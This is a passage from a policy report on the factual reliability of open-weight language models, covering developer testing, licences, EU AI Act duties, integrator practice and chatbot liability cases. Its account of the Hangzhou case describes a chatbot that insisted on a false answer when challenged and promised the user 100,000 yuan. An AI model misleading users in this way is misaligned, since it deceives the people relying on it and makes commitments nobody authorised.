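Before releasing Gemma 4, Google tested it for child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The story about Blackburn doesn't fit easily into any of these categories because it was a calmly worded, false answer to a question. Google's reviewers came closer to testing for this kind of error with Gemma 3, when they looked for "harmful associations or inaccuracies". They found fewer "ungrounded inferences" than in earlier models but gave no numbers.

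Other developers, including Moonshot and OpenAI, have concentrated on severe harms such as hacking and biological weapons. They are right to put these dangers first, but tests for them won't show whether a model falsely accuses people of crimes.

Developers may not need a new process to test for ordinary errors. For Gemma 3, staff outside the development team ran tests with hidden questions and reported the main findings to an internal council that reviews releases. The same staff could test for false accusations and report the rate to the council. The council would then have to decide what rate was too high, which is harder than running the test.

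### What the licences promise

Developers promise almost nothing about accuracy in their licences. Google provides the older Gemma models "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are fit for a particular purpose. Users are "solely responsible for Outputs and their subsequent uses", and Google excludes its liability as far as the law allows. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covered an earlier model, contains the standard disclaimer that has accompanied free software for decades. DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4 are released under standard software licences with similar wording.

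A developer that earns nothing from a download has good reason to disclaim responsibility in the licence for whatever people do with the model. A university might not release a model at all if it had to accept that responsibility. But the disclaimer is an agreement between the developer and whoever accepts the licence. Gemma gave a false answer about Blackburn, whether or not she had accepted its terms, so those terms may not protect Google if someone in her position sues for defamation.

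The older Gemma terms require users to pass on information, but they don't require Google to tell anyone about faults it discovers. Anyone who redistributes Gemma must pass on Google's restrictions, mark any files they have changed and, unless they only host the model, include a text file with a notice about the terms. Google could use the same file to give the address of a page listing known faults, which would then be included with copies that Google can't trace.

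### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, usually the developer that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. Making the weights downloadable counts as putting the model on the market. The European Commission has enforced these duties since August 2026 and can fine providers. Its guidance isn't legally binding, but it explains how the Commission applies the duties.

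| Duty | Closed model | Model under the open-source exemption | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
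| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely, and the provider can't charge for it. The licences of Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 probably qualify. Google's older Gemma terms probably don't, because they restrict how people may use the models. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't either, because large hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source". K3.1 Pro also has its own licence (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*).

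A model has *systemic risk* if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so that its reach or faults could affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below this threshold. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations.

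As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, on 14 trillion tokens. That works out to about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the lower threshold and well below the upper one of 10²⁵. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach the upper threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Google used nearly that many tokens for a much smaller model, so K3 is very probably over the threshold.

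The Commission justifies the exemption by pointing out that open-source models support research and are transparent by nature. Transparency is a fair substitute for some paperwork because outsiders can examine the model themselves. But it doesn't replace an assessment of what a very capable model might do to millions of people, especially when the provider can't take the weights back. This is a good reason to remove the exemption for models that pose systemic risk.

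These thresholds are a poor guide to factual reliability. The smallest Gemma 3 model, which scored 9.5% on Natural Questions, took about 1.2 × 10²² operations to train by the same rule of thumb. That is below the lower threshold, so there may be no duties attached to it.

Even a developer that meets the full duties may not disclose an error rate. Its documentation is supposed to help companies that build on the model understand its capabilities and limitations. The Commission's list of contents for this documentation includes intended tasks, technical specifications, integration instructions and information about the training data, but no measure of false answers. DeepSeek's technical documentation (2026) covers nearly all of these headings but gives no accuracy figures or known faults. A regulator could reasonably ask for more, because a company can't understand a model's limitations without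 knowing how often it is wrong.

### Publishing the error rate

Disclosure would be the least demanding norm. For each model, a developer would publish the shares of questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer, along with the settings and any change since the previous version. The developer would do the same for any quantized version it distributes, and list known faults.

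A developer that has run 40 tests could easily run one more. A small developer could use a free set of 600 questions, which is enough to measure a false-answer rate of 30% to within about 4 percentage points. A hobbyist who has fine-tuned a model could write "not tested". This would take almost no effort, and integrators would then know that the base model's scores may not apply.

All three shares are necessary because a developer can easily improve one by making another worse. Developers could also choose a test that their model does well on, or train on its questions, so outside testers would still need to check the leading models with questions they keep private.

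Disclosing error rates can help users who never see them, because integrators and hosts use tables of these rates to choose models and can protect their users. The most serious objection to disclosure is that it doesn't reach the people who need it. Anyone who asked Gemma about Blackburn, for example, probably hadn't checked its error rates first.

### Setting a minimum score

A minimum score would protect people who don't read model cards. Safety standards for electrical goods work this way, keeping the most dangerous products off the market so that buyers don't have to compare fire risks themselves. A minimum score could stop a company from releasing a model it knew to be very unreliable and leaving others to deal with the results.

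A minimum score would be very hard to choose. If a regulator had required at least zero on AA-Omniscience, a model that refused every question would have passed, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 would have failed, even though K2.5 handles long documents well.

The burden would fall mostly on small developers. Small models recall less because of their size, and a university can't correct that with more effort. Researchers who study hallucination also need access to models that hallucinate.

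A general minimum would therefore do more harm than good. It makes more sense to require developers to show that a model works for a particular use only if they advertise it for that use. If Google recommends Gemma for answering questions about specific topics, for example, it should be able to say how often the answers are false.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer tries the model on its own service before publishing the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company opened the service on 23 October 2026 and, by its own account, promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode reported their release on 5 November.

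Twelve days is long enough for outside testers to run benchmarks, and for hosts to prepare if they get the files early. With early access, hosts could have caught the template faults that broke most of Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM. But a model might not make a false accusation against a particular senator in that time, and if it did, the person who saw it might believe it.

Staged release also gives the developer a commercial reason to delay the weights longer than safety requires, because it is the only seller until they come out. Announcing a fixed date in advance, as Moonshot did, limits the delay.

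Many small developers have no service where they can try out a model, and running a large model for the public is expensive. They could instead send the weights to a few testers before publishing them. Requiring a full public trial from everyone would limit open release mainly to companies that already sell access to their models.

### Supporting the model afterwards

The developer is usually best placed to correct a fault at its source, because it has the training data and knows how it made the model. Without its help, every host and fine-tuner has to find and fix the same fault separately. Blackburn asked Google to remove the false material from Gemma, but the model may not have contained a stored story to delete. Google would have had to train the model to stop producing such answers, test it again and persuade people to replace their copies.

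A duty to repair every model could become very expensive. Moonshot's list of models includes Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K2.7 Code, K3 and K3.1 Pro, all apparently from 2026, and repairing them all would take staff away from making better models. Retraining can also introduce new faults, as it did in Spracklen and colleagues' experiments. Faced with such a duty, a developer that gives its work away could reasonably prefer to publish nothing.

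A duty to warn would require much less work than a duty to repair. The developer would provide an address for reports, keep a public list of confirmed faults and give every corrected version its own label, as DeepSeek did with 0813. This would be feasible for a large developer across all its models and for two university researchers with a single model. Developers should also say at release how long they will maintain the list, even if only for six months, so that integrators know when they will have to start looking for faults themselves.

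## What must a company do when it builds on an open model?

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model takes over work that the developer of a closed model would otherwise do, such as watching for faults and replacing bad versions. EU law requires little of this work unless the product has a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, and most coding assistants have no such use. Open licences don't guarantee that a model's answers are true. The company therefore has to set its own standard, and research on errors gives a fairly clear idea of what it should include.

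### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties among the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system for more than personal, non-professional activity.

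Suppose a small company sells the coding assistant from the first section to a bank, whose programmers will use it. The assistant uses a fine-tuned open-weight model that runs on an outside host's machines.

| Party | Likely role | Main duties for an ordinary coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, with exemptions for some open-source models |
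| Fine-tuner | None, unless its training was very large | None |
| Host | None of its own | None |
| Company selling the assistant | Provider of an AI system | Making sure people know they are dealing with AI |
| Bank | Deployer | Very few |

The definitions have no separate category for hosts. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online library remains the model's provider, and a host that later sells access to the same weights isn't the first to make them available. The host therefore probably has no duties as a model provider, even if it quantizes the model so heavily that the answers get worse.

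Under the AI Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any software, by giving an existing system a new purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that sends a general chat system a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

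The system's original provider must then help the new provider. Since July 2026, this duty has explicitly included telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and giving it access for testing. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Other cases are less clear, such as when staff in a personnel department use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr, whose paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems.

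An integrator can also become the provider of a model it did not help train. This happens if the developer released the model outside the EU and clearly excluded its use in the EU, and the integrator then sells a product containing the model there. An integrator should check for such an exclusion before choosing a base model.

### Most coding assistants are not high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who can get a loan and controlling safety in transport networks or robot-assisted surgery. Writing code isn't on the list, so most coding assistants aren't high-risk. One could become high-risk if its maker added a feature that scores programmers for their employer. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance interprets employment uses broadly, to include monitoring and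 evaluating workers.

A company's advertising can also affect the classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything will count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. This could be a serious problem for a company that sells a general office assistant, but it should cause little trouble for one that markets its product only for coding.

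The classification matters for factual reliability because a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and its provider must state that level in the instructions. The Act sets no accuracy requirement for an ordinary coding assistant. Its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and according to Mayer Brown, an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. Neither disclosure covers how often the assistant invents packages.

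Even the high-risk rules don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley, another law firm, gives the old and new dates:

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
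| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU delayed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

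High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. This could reward a company for never updating its model, which is easier if the model is open-weight. A company that uses a closed service may have to switch models when the developer retires the one it uses, which might count as a significant change.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

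The Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model to become the provider of a new one. If every change counted, the makers of more than 170,000 Qwen fine-tunes could all have a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore reserve that role for modifiers who significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission uses *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A modifier becomes a provider if:

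*M* > *C* / 3

*M* is the compute used for the modification, and *C* is the compute used to train the original model.

If the modifier doesn't know *C* and can't estimate it, the European Commission (2025) replaces *C* with a fixed number. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

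The lower fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. A fine-tuner who knows this figure can use 3 × 10²⁴ operations before becoming a provider. One who cannot estimate it reaches the threshold after one-ninetieth as many. Developers can prevent this problem by publishing the figure. Even if they don't, anyone who knows the model's size and the amount of training text can estimate it roughly.

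The rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original developer never creates a new model under the guidelines. Moonshot therefore keeps its duties as the provider of Kimi K3 when it trains K3 further to make K3.1 Pro. It is less certain how the rule applies to a company that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's own service, because the Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding who made the modification.

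Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi K2.5, appears to be far over the one-third threshold. A Cursor vice-president said that about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model went into the base. Cursor's own training therefore used about three quarters, which is about three times the base's compute and nine times the threshold.

This calculation is based on a company executive's remark and is not a regulator's finding. But the remark would have to be badly wrong to change the result, because Cursor would fall below the threshold only if the base model accounted for at least three-quarters of the total.

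Composer 2 might have reached the threshold for systemic risk. Its base, Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 14 trillion tokens, as Google did with the largest Gemma 3 model, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Composer 2's total would be four times that, about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is just above the threshold. The token count is an assumption, and the result also depends on counting the base's compute towards the total.

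Cursor could argue that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, because Cursor trained it mainly for programming. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a model that can do only a narrow range of tasks falls outside the rules, regardless of how much compute its training took. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission sees the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality, and the Commission's examples of narrow models are models that transcribe speech or enlarge images.

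If Cursor is a provider, its basic duties cover only its own modification. It would have to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. These duties wouldn't clearly require it to tell programmers that Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, because the documentation goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model.

### Compute is a poor guide to reliability

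The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted by Slaughter and May. Training compute is a worse proxy for factual reliability, because a very small amount of training can make a model much less reliable.

In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on only 16,000 facts damaged a small Qwen model's recall. If each fact took 100 tokens and the model went through the set 50 times, the fine-tuning would use 80 million tokens. Fine-tuning a model takes about as much compute per token as training it did, so for a base model trained on 14 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold is about 4.7 trillion tokens. The damaging fine-tune would use less than one fifty-thousandth of that.

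Some harmful changes involve no training. The faults that broke most of Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM were in a template and a parser, and hosts can quantize a model without training it. Conversely, a company could use enough compute to become a provider without changing the model's error rate.

The threshold still makes sense for its purpose, which is to decide who has to write documentation. A modifier can work out its compute before release, while a threshold based on changes in reliability would require every hobbyist to run a careful test to find out whether the law applied. The Commission also expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first. But an integrator can't assume a small fine-tune is safe just because it creates no legal duties.

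### What contracts leave to the integrator

Under a standard open licence, an integrator that downloads the weights and runs them itself has nobody to call when something goes wrong.

A closed developer sells a service, so its contract can cover more, such as a minimum uptime and notice before it withdraws a model. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI also promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. That promise would not help a customer whose product invents a software package or falsely accuses a senator of a crime. Closed developers' standard terms have generally left it to the customer to check whether answers are accurate, so an integrator that pays for a closed model still has to check them.

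A host can promise to keep its machines running, but it has little basis for promising that the model's answers are true, because it didn't train the model. It does control the settings and software that cause most of the differences between hosts, so an integrator should ask it to state in writing which version of the weights it runs, at what precision and with what settings, and to give notice before changing any of them.

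| Task | Closed service | Open-weight model at a host | Open-weight model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model running | Developer | Host | Integrator |
| Using the right settings and template | Mostly developer | Host, with checks by integrator | Integrator |
| Looking for new faults | Developer and integrator | Mostly integrator | Integrator |
| Replacing a faulty version | Developer | Integrator, if the host offers a better one | Integrator |
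| Checking that answers are right for the product | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator |

Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system will need a written agreement with each company that supplies its model or related services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

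This requirement fits open-weight models badly. A company could download Kimi K2.5 and build a recruiting tool with it without ever contacting its developer, Moonshot. An ordinary licence lets the company use the model but doesn't entitle it to help or access for testing. A developer can hardly negotiate with everyone who downloads its weights. The Commission is preparing guidelines on these relationships, which should explain whether published documentation can meet the requirement.

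The Act also allows the Commission's AI Office to publish free, voluntary contract terms for high-risk systems. A small integrator could borrow from them for other products. For example, a request for the supplier's list of known failure modes would be just as useful for a coding assistant.

### A reasonable standard of care

In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, and to keep monitoring any pre-trained models it uses. NIST leaves the details to each organisation, but the errors described in earlier sections suggest what those details should be for a product built on an open-weight model.

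The integrator should first test the whole product on questions its users ask, with the same host, instructions and search that those users will have. The base model's published scores can't replace this test, because fine-tuning and serving software can change the results. The test should count wrong answers and refusals separately.

Even a small test can be useful. If an assistant answers 10 of 200 questions wrong, its true error rate on similar questions is probably between 2% and 9%. That estimate is precise enough to show that the assistant is unfit for looking up drug doses, but not to choose between two good models.

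An integrator should also record what produced each answer: the model's name and version, the host, the settings, the instructions and any documents it supplied. If it runs the weights itself, it can record a hash of the files. Otherwise it has to rely on the host's label, which it can occasionally check cheaply with a test like Parikh's. These records can contain private information, so the integrator should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

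The product should check answers against an authoritative source wherever there is one. A coding assistant should look up packages in the registry, and also either wait before using newly published ones or use only those on an approved list. A pharmacy tool can compare a dose with an official reference, and a legal research tool can confirm that a cited case exists. Someone still has to read the case to check that it supports the argument.

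Any change to the model, host, template or settings is a reason to test again, even one that looks like an improvement. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second system's maker tested it with the old estimates, so it may then work less well even though nobody has changed it. A coding assistant could have the same problem if a new model worded its package suggestions differently and the registry check no longer recognised them.

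Comparing two versions of a model takes more questions than testing one. If an update doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%, a company that asks 200 questions before the update and a different 200 afterwards would detect the change only about half the time. With 500 questions in each test, it would detect the change about 85% of the time. Using the same questions in both tests can improve its chances, as long as nobody has trained the new model on them.

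Finally, the company should tell users which base model the product uses, who fine-tuned it and where it runs, and update this information when it changes. The AI Act doesn't clearly require this for an ordinary coding assistant, but it takes almost no effort. Some companies may want to hide their choice of model from competitors, but others may soon discover it, as happened with Cursor.

A two-person company can do most of this. It can save the model's version with each answer, add a registry lookup, write 200 test questions and put the base model's name on its website. It can't reasonably run the whole Kimi Vendor Verifier, but it can ask hosts for their results and choose one that provides them.

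The EU's Digital Omnibus extended the simpler paperwork for small firms to somewhat larger ones. That is sensible for paperwork, but a wrong dose does a patient the same harm whatever the size of the company behind it. A small company that can't afford to test a product for a dangerous use should sell a narrower product. For example, its pharmacy tool could find and display the relevant page of the official reference and leave the pharmacist to read the dose.

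## Who pays when a false output causes harm?

Courts have so far focused mainly on the company that showed the user the false answer. No court appears to have held the developer of an open-weight model liable for a copy that someone else ran. New EU rules will allow some claims against these developers for products supplied after 9 December 2026. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost private data, but not most of the losses that false statements cause.

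### Companies that had to answer for their chatbots

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt paid 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

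In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88, plus interest and fees.

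We don't know who built or ran the chatbot, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. None of this affected the result. An integrator should expect the same treatment if it lets a chatbot describe the integrator's refund policy, whether the model is open-weight, closed or a simple script. But small-claims rulings don't bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case badly, relying on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal.

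A German court went further in May 2026 by not requiring negligence. A publisher had found that searching Google for its name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI-written summary accusing it of dubious business practices and subscription traps. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The model had confused the publisher with other companies, and the first source it cited didn't mention the publisher. A similar summary appeared eight days after the publisher complained.

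Search engines in Germany are normally liable for other people's web pages only after someone tells them about an obvious violation. The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held that this protection didn't apply, because the summary was Google's own statement. It combined the sources into a newly worded assessment and made claims that none of them contained. Google had chosen to offer the feature and could have compared the text with the linked pages. The court added that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the owners of those pages had never made the accusations.

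Google argued that users could check the answers by following the links. The court replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful just because a reader could disprove it. The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words* cites studies in which barely 1% of users clicked on a source, so the links would have protected few people.

The court ordered Google to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publisher hadn't asked for damages, which normally require proof of fault under German law. The case therefore helps establish whose statement a model's answer is, but not who pays for the loss it causes. The ruling was preliminary, and Security Management reports that Google planned to appeal.

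Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case, which SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares with the Munich one. Google's AI summaries had named a company's perfumes alongside cheaper imitations. The summaries stayed close to the linked search results, and the court held that Google wasn't using the trademarks in its own advertising. The cases involve different areas of law, but they suggest that unfaithful summaries are legally riskier than faithful ones, because the company offering the summary can't attribute an invented claim to a source.

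An integrator that uses someone else's model could try to distinguish itself from Google. The Munich court ruled as it did partly because Google was the only party that could influence the algorithms, which isn't true of a small company renting an open-weight model from a host. The court's other reason, that Google had introduced the feature and offered it to the public, applies equally to the integrator.

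### Why OpenAI and a Chinese company didn't pay

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. OpenAI had both trained and run the model. A Georgia court dismissed the case in May 2025 without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and admitted that he hadn't believed the answer.

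The court also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a chatbot it knew would sometimes invent facts. That rule would have made OpenAI liable for every false answer however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucination led the industry, and Walters didn't call anyone to dispute this.

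Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, cautions that such a weak case reveals little about stronger ones. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. Goldman also sees a problem with judging care by industry standards, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets them, while smaller companies may struggle to meet them. That could matter a great deal to a university or a two-person company that publishes a fine-tune.

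The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took a similar approach in December 2025. A user named Liang had asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The defendant ran the chatbot on its own model.

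According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court held that the promise didn't bind the company, because a chatbot can't make promises of its own and the company had never intended to make this one. It treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the company would be liable only if it was at fault. The court then examined three duties:

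- The company must review illegal or harmful content strictly, but the law doesn't require every answer to be accurate.
- It must display clear warnings about the model's limits, with more specific ones for questions about people's safety or property.
- It must use the industry's usual methods to keep the service as reliable as the market average, and do more in fields such as medicine.

The court found that the company had met all three duties and that Liang had suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed.

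Air Canada's chatbot and the one Liang used both falsely promised money, but only Air Canada had to pay. Moffatt had asked the airline about its own prices and spent money because of the answer, while Liang had asked a general chatbot about a university and lost nothing. An integrator whose product answers questions about its own business is therefore in a weaker legal position than the developer of a general chatbot, even if both use the same weights.

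### Robby Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely placed him at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. Starbuck then sued Google for $15 million over 22 statements, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. The same article reports that no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of autumn 2025.

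On 24 July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At this stage Starbuck only had to describe facts under which he could possibly win, so the court didn't decide whether Google had defamed him. Both sides treat him as a public figure for now, so he must eventually prove *actual malice*, meaning that the people responsible knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were.

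Starbuck's best argument is that he had warned Google. He says its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Walters had no comparable evidence. But the judge hadn't seen the letters, and they may not have mentioned the same accusations.

His other evidence is much weaker. Starbuck says Google's chatbot generated text stating that Google had deliberately biased it against him and that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. The judge called the theory of deliberate bias sensational but allowed both claims to go forward until the parties exchange evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also singles out this theory of malice as the unusual part of the case. A model that makes up criminal records could easily make up a confession or a user count, so Starbuck will need Google's records.

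The tools in the suit include one the judge calls the Gemma chatbot. Gemma is also the open-weight model family that Google withdrew from its AI Studio website after the false story about Senator Blackburn. But Starbuck is suing over what Google's own tools produced, not over the output of copies that other people downloaded.

| Case | Did the defendant run the model itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|
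| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Unknown | Airline paid $812.02, including interest and fees |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Yes | Dismissed |
| Liang's case in Hangzhou | Yes | Dismissed |
| Publisher v. Google in Munich | Yes | Google ordered to stop, no damages sought |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Yes | Settled |
| Starbuck v. Google | Yes | Continuing |

### What changes in the EU on 9 December

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes companies liable for defective products even if they were careful. It explicitly counts software as a product, whether customers download it or use it online, and its introductory notes mention AI systems. The Hangzhou court took the opposite approach.

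EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't use the Directive directly against a private company. A court would have to interpret the country's existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, so claimants need to check what their own country has passed.

The new rules apply only to products placed on the EU market or put into service after that date. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, so the weights probably remain under the old rules, which date from 1985 and don't mention software. An integrator that starts selling an assistant built on K3 in 2027 comes under the new rules and could be strictly liable for a fault in K3 even if Moonshot is not.

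A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, its instructions and whether it continues to learn. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant can't win just by showing that another model invents fewer packages.

Claimants face a harder problem because the Directive's introductory notes exclude information from the meaning of "product". The EU's highest court made a similar distinction in 2021, under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A company sued over a chatbot's answer will probably cite this case. The claimant can reply that producing answers is the chatbot's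 function, whereas the newspaper was only the paper the advice was printed on. No court has settled this question under the new Directive.

If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is liable together with the product's maker. A model inside a coding assistant is a component. A host may also be liable, because the Directive counts an online service as a component if the product can't work without it. A host that quantized a model so heavily that the assistant became dangerous could therefore be liable under the Directive, although it probably has no duties of its own under the AI Act.

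**Substantial modification.** A company that substantially changes a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as its maker. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker hadn't foreseen, and also creates or increases a hazard. This test suits fine-tuning better than the AI Act's test of computing power, because fine-tuning that uses little computing power can greatly increase a hazard. The company can escape liability by showing that the defect is in a part it didn't change, but this is difficult when fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model.

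A maker can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product, unless the defect comes from software, or a missing safety update, that was still within its control. A closed developer controls its model for as long as it runs the service. An open-weight developer can't update other people's copies, so it is more likely to keep this defence. The integrator can replace the model in its own product and may be liable if it leaves a dangerous one in place.

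A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

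A company can't use its terms of service or an "as is" licence to escape liability to an injured person. Warnings still affect how much safety people can expect, but a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe.

### Losses the Directive leaves out

Only people can claim under the Directive, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss from a false answer | Does the Directive cover it? |
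|---|---|
| A patient takes a wrong dose and is injured | Yes, if the product was defective |
| A false accusation causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly |
| A false accusation damages someone's reputation | No |
| A passenger pays too much for a flight | No |
| Malware destroys someone's family photos | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
| Malware destroys a bank's business records | No |

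None of the claimants in the four decided cases could have recovered under the Directive. Moffatt lost only money, Walters and Liang had no actual loss, and the Munich publisher is a company. The Directive will matter most for false answers that lead to physical injury, and perhaps for coding assistants and agents that damage people's files.

The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for lost money or reputation therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law.

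### When is a free release commercial?

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A model has to meet both conditions, so publishing its weights is not enough to exempt it.

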